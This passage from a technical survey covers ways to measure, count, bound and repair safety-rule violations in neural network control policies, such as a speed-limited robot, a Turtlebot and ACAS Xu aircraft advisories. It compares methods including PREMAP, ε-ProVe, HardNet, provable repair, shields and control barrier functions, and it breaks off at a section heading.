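These measures can rank policies in quite different orders. Suppose a rule limits a robot's speed whenever a person is near, and a person is near throughout every run of 1,000 steps. The cost of a step is the excess speed in metres per second. Here are three invented policies:

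| Policy | Largest excess | Violating share | Steps in violation | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 m/s | 0.3% | 40% | 40 |
| B | 1 m/s | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| C | 2 m/s | 0.3% | 0.025% | 0.5 |

Policy A slightly exceeds the speed limit in 400 steps of every run. Policy B would exceed it for inputs in a fifth of the region but never encounters those inputs. Policy C complies in 999 of 1,000 runs and exceeds the limit by 2 m/s for 250 steps in the other.

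By volume, B is by far the worst and A looks nearly compliant. A test of A on 1,000 uniformly random inputs would find about three violations, but a real run contains 400, because the policy visits its violating set 133 times as often as uniform sampling does. Training may be the cause, since if going slightly too fast earns reward, training will steer the policy towards inputs where it can do so.

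A budget of 1 on the average cost rejects A and accepts C, although only C ever passes a person at 2 m/s over the limit. C stays within the budget because its one terrible run is averaged with 999 good ones. An engineer worried about such runs can instead limit the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of runs. That average is 50 for C and 40 for A, so C now ranks worse than A.

An excess speed has a physical meaning, but the Turtlebot's shortfall is only a difference between two scores. Because the policy takes the highest-scoring action, the only informative thing about the shortfall is whether it is zero. The robot drives into the obstacle whether forward scores higher by 0.01 or by 10, and multiplying all the scores by ten would multiply the shortfall by ten without changing any action.

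The share of a region in which a policy violates a rule depends on how the engineer represents the inputs. If the input is a distance from 1 to 100 metres and the policy violates the rule between 1 and 2 metres, that share is 1 per cent. If the input is the logarithm of the distance, the same violations make up 15 per cent of the region.

A violation probability applies only to one policy in one setting. Marzari and colleagues stress in their 2026 survey that a policy affects the distribution of states it encounters. Retraining the policy to remove one violating set can therefore make it enter another more often, and moving it to a different building can change the probability without any retraining.

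### Counting violations exactly

An exact count needs only an ordinary verifier. Marzari and colleagues run it twice on a box of inputs, once to look for an input that violates the rule and once to look for one that obeys it. The whole box complies if the first check finds nothing, and violates the rule if the second finds nothing. If both checks find an input, the program halves the box and repeats them on each half.

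The border between inputs that obey the rule and inputs that break it is usually slanted, so no finite number of boxes fits it exactly, and the program stops at a fixed resolution. On a toy network with two inputs and a grid spacing of 0.01, the program counted violations at 8,951 of 10,201 points, or 87.7 per cent.

Counting the inputs that violate a rule is harder than deciding whether any exist. The previous section turned a 3-SAT formula into a network whose violating inputs are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. Counting those inputs therefore means counting the formula's solutions, which is a standard #P-complete problem. (The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", contains the counting versions of the yes-or-no problems in NP.) Marzari and colleagues use a one-to-one match of this kind to prove that counting violations is #P-complete. Listing the violating inputs is at least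 as hard, since a complete list also gives the count. Even guaranteeing an estimate to within a constant factor is NP-hard, because the estimate must still distinguish zero violations from one.

Exact counting is slow even for small networks. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, it took between three and four hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. It did not finish on any of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks in the published comparison. The rule tested there was that "clear of conflict" must not be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower, and 34 of the 45 networks break it.

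The same paper offers an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples violating inputs, cuts the region at their median along one dimension, keeps one side at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough to count its violating inputs exactly. After s cuts, it multiplies that count by 2ˢ. Each cut keeps a given violating input with probability ½, however uneven the cut is, so the estimate is right on average.

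To get a lower bound, the program divides the estimate by 2^β. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a single run exceeds the true value is below 2^(−β). Marzari and colleagues chose β = 0.02, so a single run gives almost no assurance, but they take the smallest result of 350 runs, which reduces the probability of an overestimate to below 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. Applying the same procedure to the compliant inputs gives an upper bound.

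For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took about four hours to place the share of inputs that violate a rule between 0.45 and 5.01 per cent. For the same network and rule, the ε-ProVe paper reports an estimate of 0.75 per cent from testing a million random inputs, which took 0.6 seconds on a different computer. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.01 percentage points, so simple sampling measures the share much better when violations are this common. However, an engineer repairing the policy also needs to know where the violations are, which can't be determined from the share alone.

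### Bounding the set from inside and outside

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, locate the set with straight lines instead. Linear relaxation, the method used to prove rules in the previous section, gives a lower and an upper line for the margin f(x) on any piece of the region. The policy complies wherever the lower line is above zero and violates the rule wherever the upper line is below zero. Elsewhere, the lines don't show whether it complies. According to *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), PREMAP repeatedly splits the region and uses these bounds to determine which parts lie inside the set and which lie outside.

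In the three-neuron network, take the piece from x = 2 to x = 3. The first neuron is on and the third is off, so only the middle one needs a relaxation:

f(x) ≥ 9 − 4x + 8α(x − 2.5), for any α between 0 and 1.

Choosing α = ½ gives the best bound on the lowest value. The line is then constant at −1, which is the true minimum, but it doesn't prove that any point complies. With α = 0 the line is 9 − 4x. It drops to −3 at the right-hand end, so it gives a worse bound on the minimum, but it stays above zero up to x = 2.25, which proves that a quarter of the piece complies. This is why Zhang and colleagues tune the slopes to maximise the volume they can decide rather than the bound at the worst point.

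The network complies everywhere below 2.25 and above 3, which covers 3.25 of the region's 4 units, or 81 per cent. This is already enough to prove a weaker rule, such as "the policy complies on at least 80 per cent of the region". Zhang and colleagues call such a rule a quantitative property and write it (I, O, p), where p is the required share. Cutting the region again at 2.5 makes f linear on both sides of the cut, which shows that the violating set is exactly the interval from 2.25 to 2.75.

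These bounds are deterministic. If PREMAP stops early, the set still contains the whole inner approximation and lies entirely within the outer one, though the inner approximation may be too small and the outer one too large.

### Sampling with a guarantee

ε-ProVe replaces the lines with random samples. It draws n inputs from a box and labels the box safe if all of them comply, or unsafe if all of them violate the rule. Otherwise it halves the box and tries again, until the boxes reach a minimum size. It does not label what is left.

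If more than 0.5 per cent of a box violates the rule, the chance that n independent samples all miss the violations is below 0.995ⁿ, which is 0.1 per cent at n = 1,379. For 99.9 per cent confidence that up to 10,000 such judgements are all right, n rises only to about 3,250, and Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

Under this guarantee, up to 0.5 per cent of every "safe" box may violate the rule, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that some box is worse than that. ε-ProVe is therefore not sound in the way a verifier is. For the ACAS Xu network above, it took 27 seconds to list 2,462 safe boxes, which covered 97.5 per cent of the region. For another network, it classified the whole region as safe after one batch of samples. The samples alone could not confirm that result, but Marzari and colleagues then did so with a conventional verifier.

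A list of thousands of boxes is also hard to read or use. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces RF-ProVe, a method meant to produce fewer, larger boxes. It labels 20,000 random inputs by whether they belong to the target set, then trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each tree divides the region into boxes with a few yes-or-no questions, each about one input variable. RF-ProVe collects the boxes whose training examples all belong to the set. If a box contains too few examples to be convincing, RF-ProVe draws fresh samples there and discards the box if any of them falls outside the set.

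The fresh samples reduced the share of wrongly included volume from 3.4 to 0.3 per cent on a task in which an aircraft rejoins a formation (Dubins rejoin). On the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, they reduced it only from 0.39 to 0.3 per cent.

RF-ProVe's guarantees are weaker than its headline settings suggest. Its formula gives 1,379 samples per box for 99.9 per cent confidence, without ε-ProVe's adjustment for the number of boxes. It would need about 2,760 samples per box to have that confidence in 1,024 candidate boxes at once. A theorem also guarantees that the boxes will cover most of the set if the set consists of large enough blocks. However, the theorem requires over a billion training samples for the four inputs of the pole-balancing task, and the experiments used 20,000. The coverage that Marzari and colleagues report is therefore a useful estimate from test samples,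 but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### How the methods compare

The comparison in the 2026 survey comes from the RF-ProVe experiments. Coverage is the share of the true set that a method finds, and error is the share of the returned set that lies outside the true set. The figures for vertical collision avoidance are averages over all the networks in the VCAS benchmark. The number of pieces comes from the original paper.

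| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS) | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Pole on a cart | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
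| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

On the aircraft networks, the exact method took 1 hour 45 minutes, while each of the others found 90 per cent of the set in less than 13 seconds. The exact method spends most of its time on the remaining 10 per cent. The approximate methods stopped at a target of 75 per cent for the pole and the lander and 90 per cent for the two aircraft tasks, so small differences in coverage mean little. Only RF-ProVe reached the target on Dubins rejoin, where ε-ProVe ran into memory problems.

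In these tests, the set consisted of the inputs at which a chosen action, or a pair of actions in Dubins rejoin, scored highest. Finding this set takes the same computation as finding a violating set, but the result doesn't measure how safe these policies are.

Whether the engineer lists the compliant inputs or the violating ones affects safety. If her list covers 90 per cent of the compliant inputs, she can treat the missing tenth as suspect and is only somewhat overcautious. If it covers 90 per cent of the violating inputs, she misses a tenth of the violations. Wrong entries are also more dangerous in a list of compliant inputs, where they label violations as safe, than in a list of violating inputs, where they only raise false alarms. She should therefore list the compliant inputs and keep the error low, or find a set that contains every violating input. Even an error of 0.3 per cent may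 matter, because it is a share of volume, and policy A spent 40 per cent of its steps in a set of that size.

### Levels of severity

All the measures so far divide outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. Marzari and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on hierarchical safety, let the engineer define several levels of acceptability. The engineer lists the safe outputs, then a larger set that also includes tolerable ones, and so on. The verifier reports the smallest of these sets that is certain to contain the policy's choice at every point of the region.

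One of their examples has five possible outputs. Outputs 2, 3 and 5 are safe, output 1 is tolerable and output 4 is unacceptable. For a certain region, interval bounds place the scores as follows:

- output 1: between 0.8 and 7.4
- output 2: between 3.5 and 15.5
- output 3: between 3.4 and 6.7
- output 4: between −11 and −0.5
- output 5: between 3.2 and 18.2

Output 4 can never score highest, because its maximum possible score is below the minimum possible score of every other output, but any of the other four might. An ordinary verifier would have to split the region to find out whether output 1 ever scores highest, while the graded check can stop here and report that the policy is at least tolerable, which the paper calls "abstract safe".

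In a test on 50 small photographs, the verifier α,β-CROWN had 100 seconds per image to check whether a classifier kept its label when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255. The strictest grade of compliance required the exact class, a looser one required the right category, such as mammals, and the loosest required only that the classifier not confuse animals with vehicles.

| What the classifier must get right | Exact class proved | Only the looser grade proved | Violated | Undecided |
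|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact class | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| The category | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Animal or vehicle | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

Looser questions were also easier to settle, although in the worst case the graded problem is still NP-complete.

A second test used a simulated robot that follows a person around a house. In one situation the person walks towards the robot, which should back away quickly without turning. The paper compares three disturbances of the robot's cameras: a bright patch, slight noise in every input and a patch of dead pixels. Under a yes-or-no rule, the robot fails in all three cases. Under the graded rule, the bright patch and the noise lead at worst to a slow or turning retreat, which counts as tolerable, and only the dead pixels lead to unsafe speeds. Marzari and colleagues used ε-ProVe for this test, so the verdicts have a statistical guarantee rather than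 a proof.

The grades are meaningful only if the hierarchy groups classes that are safe to confuse. Another of their examples puts "stop" and "yield" signs in one group, which makes confusing them a tolerable error. Reading "yield" as "stop" delays the car by a few seconds, but reading "stop" as "yield" can send it into a junction without stopping. Tolerating both errors is safe only if the car stops at either sign, as they suggest. In the photograph test, horses belong to both the mammals and the land vehicles, so confusing a horse with a truck counts as tolerable at the category level.

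A graded verdict still reflects the worst case, so if one point in the region leads to an unacceptable output, the whole region gets the lowest grade. An engineer can avoid this by measuring each grade separately, for example by estimating the probability of tolerable errors and the probability of unacceptable ones.

### Chance and adversaries

The case for accepting approximate compliance is strongest when the region contains inputs that never occur, such as the impossible brightness patterns that the colonoscopy rules covered, because rejecting a policy for its behaviour on them does not improve safety. The risk from violations should also be compared with other risks. If a policy causes an accident once in ten million runs and a sensor fault causes one in every hundred thousand, the engineer should work on the sensor first. The 2026 survey adds that knowing the size and position of the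 violating set helps engineers direct further training and judge the remaining risk, which they cannot do with only a pass-or-fail verdict.

This reasoning assumes that inputs arrive independently of the policy's mistakes, but an adversary searches for inputs that cause them. If a violating set fills 0.3 per cent of the region, someone who tries inputs at random will need about 333 attempts on average. If it fills a billionth, they will need about a billion, but an attacker with access to the network's gradients can use them to guide the search. A gradient search usually found a violation in one of the glider controllers described earlier, although random tests had made it look nearly compliant. An attacker needs only one violating input and can reuse it against every copy of the policy.

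When an attacker chooses the inputs, the violation probability measured in normal use is irrelevant. ε-ProVe's guarantee helps little, because the attacker will aim for the 0.5 per cent of a "safe" box that may violate the rule. Only a proof for the whole region rules out such an attack, and the region should contain the inputs that the attacker can produce. For example, someone with a bright lamp can wash out part of a camera image but cannot set every pixel at will. A proof over this smaller region is easier to obtain and just as useful against that attacker.

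Training can have a similar effect even when nobody intends harm. If breaking the rule earns more reward, training tends to produce a policy that reaches the inputs where it can break the rule, as happened with policy A. A small share of violating inputs therefore gives little reassurance whenever violations increase reward.

Statistical evidence also requires many runs when accidents are rare. To be 99.9 per cent confident that fewer than one run in a million contains a violation, an engineer needs about 6.9 million independent runs without one, and she has to repeat them if she retrains the policy. The survey lists such rare events over long runs among the open problems, since worst-case methods either miss or exaggerate them.

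A sensible standard for many robots would combine the two approaches. It would require a proof that the most severe violations cannot happen anywhere in the region, and a measured limit on how often milder ones occur in use. For the speed rule, this could mean proving that the robot never exceeds the limit by more than 0.5 m/s and capping the number of steps in which it exceeds the limit at all. C would fail this standard because one run in a thousand has a severe violation. B would also fail, even though its violations never occur in use, unless the engineer can show that the robot cannot meet the inputs that cause them and remove those inputs from the region.

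## How can the remaining violations be prevented?

Once a verifier has found violations, an engineer can edit the network's weights until the rule holds, have a separate program override forbidden actions while the robot is running, or add an output layer that can't produce a forbidden output, whatever the network's weights. Training on a bound for the whole region may also end in a proof that the rule holds, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will.

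### Output layers that stay within limits

Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, describe such a layer for rules whose permitted outputs form a polytope with corners v₁ to v_M. Their network, ConstraintNet, computes one number per corner, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights p₁ to p_M that add up to 1. The output is

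f(x) = p₁v₁ + … + p_M v_M.

A weighted average of the polytope's corners can't lie outside the polytope. If a car's acceleration must stay between −3 and 1 metres per second squared, the corners are −3 and 1. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give an acceleration of 0, and no weights give −4. The weights never reach 0 or 1, so the car can get arbitrarily close to full braking but never reach it.

The corners of the allowed region can change from one input to the next. In one example, ConstraintNet locates the eyes and nose in a photograph, and the constraints keep them inside a box drawn by a face detector, with the eyes above the nose. A human expert, a rule-based program or another neural network has to supply the constraint as an extra input. If the face detector draws its box in the wrong place, ConstraintNet will put the eyes and nose in the wrong place too.

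### Blending several predictors

Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, build the region into the network as well. Each rule i gets a proximity function qᵢ(x), which is zero everywhere in the rule's region and rises towards 1 with distance from it. The network contains a separate predictor for every combination of rules that can apply together. With two rules there are four, and their weights are:

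- G₀₀, which obeys neither rule: q₁q₂
- G₁₀, which obeys the first: (1 − q₁)q₂
- G₀₁, which obeys the second: q₁(1 − q₂)
- G₁₁, which obeys both: (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

The final output is the weighted average of the four predictors' outputs. Suppose it must lie between 0.7 and 1 in the first region and between 0.5 and 0.8 in the second. An input inside the first region and some distance from the second might have q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 0.5. The two predictors that may break the first rule then get zero weight, and the other two get 0.5 each. If G₁₀ gives 0.95 and G₁₁ gives 0.75, the final output is 0.85, which is within the first region's range. This works whenever the permitted set is convex, meaning that any average of permitted outputs is also permitted.

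Where the regions overlap, G₁₁ must produce an output between 0.7 and 0.8. If the second rule instead required an output of at most 0.5, no output would satisfy both rules, and someone would have to decide which one takes priority. The number of predictors can also double with each new rule.

Mell and colleagues tested the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They count an advisory as unsafe if no later advisory could then prevent a near collision, meaning that the intruder is within 100 feet vertically when the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Earlier researchers had worked out the region in which each of the nine advisories is unsafe and found thousands of inputs at which ordinary networks gave an unsafe one. Because the regions account for later steps, these one-step rules avoid the problem of the robot in the dead end.

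An unsafe advisory must not have the highest score. The outputs this rule permits do not form a convex set, so blending two predictors that obey it could break it. For example, suppose the Turtlebot scores forward, left and right, and forward is unsafe. The scores (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1) both rank a turn first, but their average, (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), ranks forward first. Mell and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which an unsafe advisory must have the lowest score. This rule is a set of linear inequalities, so the outputs it permits form a convex set. Each predictor computes its scores and then resets the score of any unsafe advisory to 0.0001 below the lowest.

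Nine rules could have required 512 predictors, but 30 were enough. The predictors share four of their six hidden layers and have 2,880 neurons in total, compared with 270 in the standard network. Mell and colleagues trained networks for two of the possible previous advisories.

| Previous advisory | Network | Accuracy | Unsafe advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Standard | 96.87% | 0.22% |
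| | Safe | 96.69% | 0% |
| Climb at 1,500 feet per minute | Standard | 93.89% | 0.20% |
| | Safe | 94.78% | 0% |

The guarantee cost almost no accuracy, though the safe network had ten times as many neurons, which may have made up for some loss.

In part of the input space, every advisory is unsafe. One of them must still have the highest score, so no network can obey all nine rules there. A ground robot could have an extra stop action that no rule forbids, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the engineer has to choose a fallback in advance, such as the advisory that leaves the largest gap.

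### Moving a forbidden output to a permitted one

A projection layer leaves permitted outputs alone and moves forbidden ones to the edge of the permitted set. For a single linear constraint a'y ≤ b on the output y, Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, use the formula

y − a × relu(a'y − b)/‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a. This is the nearest permitted output.

Suppose the Turtlebot's network scores forward at 0.9, left at 0.6 and right at 0.1 on both sides of the region's border, which lies at a front reading of 0.185. Inside the region, forward must score no higher than left and no higher than right. This is the convex rule from the aircraft example, with ties allowed for simplicity.

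When the formula is applied to the first inequality alone, forward exceeds left by 0.3, so the formula moves 0.15 from forward to left. The result, (0.75, 0.75, 0.1), still violates the second inequality because forward exceeds right. When the formula is applied to the second inequality alone, forward exceeds right by 0.8, so the formula moves 0.4 from forward to right. The result, (0.5, 0.6, 0.5), satisfies both inequalities.

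HardNet's formula for several constraints moves every violated one exactly to its limit. Forward then equals left and also equals right, so all three scores become 0.533. The rule holds, but the network's preference for left has disappeared, and without a margin the robot might even break the tie by driving forward. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, instead compute a candidate for every subset of the constraints, discard those that break a rule and keep the nearest of the rest. Here that is (0.5, 0.6, 0.5). (Their layer can also learn to slide a candidate along the edge of the permitted set, which this example leaves out.)

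| Front reading | Layer | Forward | Left | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.186, just outside | Any projection | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Forward |
| 0.184, just inside | CAffNet | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Left |
| 0.184, just inside | HardNet | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 | Three-way tie |
| 0.184, just inside | Reset forward to below the lowest | 0.0999 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Left |

With CAffNet, a 2 mm change in the reading takes the score for forward from 0.3 above the score for left to 0.1 below it. If sensor noise makes the reading move back and forth across the border, the robot will switch between driving forward and turning.

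Blending makes the change in the scores gradual. Mell and colleagues' proximity function is

q = 1 − exp(−(d/σ₁)^σ₂),

where d is the distance from the region. Take σ₁ = 0.01 and σ₂ = 2, and blend the first row of the table with the last. Forward's score is then about 0.1 at the border and climbs smoothly to 0.9 outside it. It overtakes left's 0.6 at a distance of about 0.01, or a reading of 0.195. The robot still switches abruptly at that point, because it always takes the top-scoring action. So blending has moved the switch outwards by a centimetre, and the robot now turns at some inputs where driving forward was allowed. Blending helps more when the output is itself a command, such as a speed, because the command then changes gradually too.

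### What projection layers cost

HardNet requires that some output satisfies all the constraints at every input. It also requires the constraints to be linearly independent, so there can be no more two-sided constraints than outputs. CAffNet, the method of Zhao and colleagues, requires only the first condition, but m constraints can have up to 2ᵐ − 1 subsets. In a test on 1,000 small optimisation problems, CAffNet took 1.3 seconds and broke no constraints. HardNet took less than 2 milliseconds but broke nearly all the equality constraints, which didn't meet its assumptions because of the problem's structure. A conventional solver took 26 seconds.

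Min and Azizan prove that if a family of networks can approximate every continuous function, then with their layer added it can still approximate every continuous function that obeys the rule. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the approximation. According to *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026), researchers know less about how close such networks come to the best permitted solution, particularly when the layer changes the output a lot.

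A correct rule can also improve accuracy. Min and Azizan trained networks to fit a curve over the range from −2 to 2, using 50 points that all lay between −1.2 and 1.2. The rule excluded a different area on each part of the full range. The mean squared error was 1.85 for a plain network, 2.36 for one trained with penalties and 0.16 for HardNet. Away from the training points, the penalised network broke the rule by as much as 3.7.

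*SLP-ProbHard* (2026) traces about a dozen layers of this general kind published since 2021. Several recent ones deal with curved constraints, for which there is usually no simple formula. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constraints with linear approximations near the current output, corrects the output a little and repeats. Under certain conditions, this brings the violation below any tolerance the engineer chooses. Since the tolerance is not zero, she would have to tighten the constraints by the same amount to be sure that the original ones hold.

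### Repairing a trained network

Provable repair changes the weights of a finished network so that the rule holds on a given polytope. The three-neuron network from the section on training is small enough to repair by hand:

f(x) = 1 − 4 relu(x − 2) + 8 relu(x − 2.5) − 4 relu(x − 3).

The network f must satisfy f(x) ≥ 0 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 but dips to −1 at x = 2.5. If we change only the constant 1 and the weights −4, 8 and −4, the neurons still switch at the same places, so f stays linear between 0, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. The constraint therefore holds on the whole region if it holds at these five points. Each point gives one linear inequality in the changes, so a linear program can find the smallest repair.

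| Repair | Total change in the weights | f(2.5) | f(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Raise the constant to 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Change the first weight to −2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Halve all three weights | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The repair that changes the weights least does not necessarily change behaviour least. The smallest repair raises the output everywhere, so if the region were only part of the input space, it could make the robot turn where it should drive forward. The last repair leaves the output unchanged outside the dip but changes the weights eight times as much.

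Changing an earlier layer would also move the points where neurons switch on or off, so the problem would no longer be linear. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids this by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and only determines which neurons are on. The repair changes one layer of the other copy, which computes the output. The linear program either finds the smallest repair for that layer or proves that none exists.

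They applied the method to one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which broke a rule over a five-dimensional region. Their program could list the linear pieces of a network this size only on two-dimensional slices, so they repaired ten slices that contained violations, which took 21 seconds. The rule allowed either of two advisories. A linear program can't express that "or", so they required whichever of the two already scored higher. Only the last layer could be repaired in this way.

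The repaired network obeys the rule everywhere on the ten slices, but the slices have zero volume in the five-dimensional region. The repair corrected all but 290 of 5,466 other known violations. It caused no violations among 5,466 sampled inputs that the network had handled correctly, whereas ordinary further training on points from the slices caused 650.

Repair reduced accuracy on other inputs more in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Before repair, the network's accuracy was 96.5 per cent on clear images and about 20 per cent on foggy ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur took 100 images and required the correct label at every level of fog from none to full, which produced 16,024 key points. The repair took 11 minutes and raised accuracy on other foggy images to 62 per cent, but lowered accuracy on clear images by 2.4 percentage points. Repairing the next layer took only 18 seconds but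 lowered accuracy on clear images by 5.9 points.

Later methods try to limit the side effects of repair or to cover larger regions. Changing weights can alter the function globally, so *Neural network editing* (Fu, 2024) adds a local patch instead. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) proves that the time for such patching grows only linearly with the number of faulty linear pieces, although a large network may have very many. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) repairs a network on polytopes given by their corners, without needing a second copy of the network.

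Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, bound the output with straight lines, as verifiers do, but treat the new weights as unknowns in the bounds. They report repairing networks that broke rules from the verification competition, as well as image classifiers and a BERT language model whose answers had to stay the same under small changes to the input. Enforcing a rule over the entire input space is still difficult. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, want predictions to stay the same when a sensitive attribute changes, and the best figure they report for the whole input space is 93 per cent.

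### Overriding actions at run time

A shield is a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces forbidden ones. For the Turtlebot, it would check the eighteen inequalities and, if the input is in the region and forward has the top score, choose the higher-scoring turn. If forward, left and right score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the shield chooses left. It needs no access to the policy's weights, and it can enforce "left or right" directly, without a convex approximation. If the engineer has a list of inputs for which the policy is proved to comply, such as PREMAP produces, she can switch the shield off for those inputs.

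Min and Azizan object that shielding separates learning from enforcement and often reduces performance. A policy trained without the shield may keep choosing the same forbidden action. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues added their projection to a network only after training, the simulated robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. When they trained the network with the projection, the robot arrived near the goal without a collision.

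A control barrier function limits the action before the danger is immediate. It assigns each state x a number h(x) that is at least zero only in safe states, and requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Let h be the distance between a robot and a wall, and v its speed towards the wall. Then dh/dt = −v, so the condition is v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 1 m/s when the wall is a metre away and at 0.1 m/s when it is 10 cm away. If it updates its speed every 0.1 seconds, each step uses up at most a tenth of the remaining distance, so it never reaches the wall. A rule about single decisions thus keeps the whole trajectory safe, and the speed limit tightens gradually instead of appearing at a border.

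The proof assumes that the robot can always slow down as fast as the speed limit requires. Following this limit down from 1 m/s requires a deceleration of 1 m/s². If the brakes can manage only 0.5 m/s², soon no command satisfies both the speed limit and the braking limit. A smaller α avoids this conflict by making the robot slow down earlier, as long as the robot starts far enough away.

Avoiding an obstacle with flat sides involves another "or" condition, because the robot only has to be on the outer side of one of them. Zhao and colleagues combine the sides into a single smooth function and subtract a buffer so that any error keeps the robot too far from the obstacle rather than too close. With their settings, the buffer for a four-sided obstacle keeps the robot up to 14 cm further away than necessary.

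The usual way to enforce barrier conditions is with a filter that solves a small optimisation problem at every moment to find the permitted command nearest to the controller's proposal. Min and Azizan compared such a filter with HardNet on a simulated robot that had to avoid two obstacles. Neither broke the conditions, but the filter's average score, which combines distance from the target with control effort (lower is better), was 948 and HardNet's was 519. A network trained with penalties scored 480 but broke the conditions. The filter corrected a fixed controller designed without accounting for obstacles, while HardNet learned from whole trajectories, so the gap between their scores reflects the training as well as the method of enforcement.

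Hard limits are also useful while a robot is still learning. In *Towards safe and efficient learning in the wild*, Padalkar, Stulp and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on a real connector-insertion task. Solving a small optimisation problem kept the arm's planned movements within linear limits, even when it explored at random. A shield or barrier added only after deployment would not protect the robot and the connector during training.

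When the surroundings change, the barrier must change too. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) recomputes a barrier only near a new obstacle. In two test problems, repair was impossible when the recomputed area was 0.6 times its default size. Repair took 12 and 15 seconds at the default size, and 95 and 160 seconds at 1.2 times that size.

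### Deciding whether the rule applies

A repaired network needs the region's definition only during the repair. Shields, projection layers and safe predictors need it at every decision because they must determine which rules apply to the current input. For the Turtlebot, this check takes eighteen comparisons. Mell and colleagues needed a function that is zero exactly when an aircraft's state is inside the unsafe region, and they could compute one because the state consists of a few physical quantities.

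If the test is a learned classifier, the guarantee holds only where the classifier is right. Suppose it misses 2 per cent of the inputs in the region, and the original policy breaks the rule at 10 per cent of the inputs there. If these errors were independent, the protected policy would still break the rule at 0.2 per cent of inputs in the region. But they may well coincide, because an obstacle that is hard to recognise is hard for both networks. In the worst case, every missed input is a violation and the rate is 2 per cent. The engineer can lower the classifier's threshold so that it misses fewer inputs, but the robot will then turn away from more obstacles that aren't there.

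## What changes when the input has thousands of dimensions?

Halving the range of each input of a network with five inputs produces 32 boxes. A network that reads handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving the range of each one produces about 10²³⁶ boxes, far more than any verifier could check. That makes it hard to compute anything over a large region. Specifying the region is a separate difficulty, which a faster verifier would not solve. An engineer could write "obstacle ahead" for the Turtlebot as a list of inequalities, but nobody can do the same for "pedestrian ahead" in a photograph.

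A rule becomes hard to check when its region is wide in hundreds of directions at once. Covering all possible 28 by 28 images with regions in which each pixel may move by 2/255 would take about 10¹⁴¹⁵ regions. A large number of inputs does not by itself make a rule hard to check. α,β-CROWN settled rules for a photograph classifier with 150,528 inputs, but some of those rules allowed only one pixel to change.

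### Boxes and balls

Boxes also fit curved sets badly. A disc fills 79 per cent of the square around it, and a ball fills 52 per cent of its cube. In ten dimensions the ball fills only 0.25 per cent of the cube, and in 40 it fills a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻²¹. The rest of the volume is in the corners. If each face of the cube is a distance of 1 from the centre, the corners are 3.2 away in ten dimensions and 28 away in 784.

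In high dimensions, a verifier that replaces a ball with the box around it has to prove the rule almost entirely at points outside the ball, where the rule may well be false. Using a box inside the ball is no better, because the largest cube that fits in a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.4 per cent of it.

### Rare errors that are close to most points

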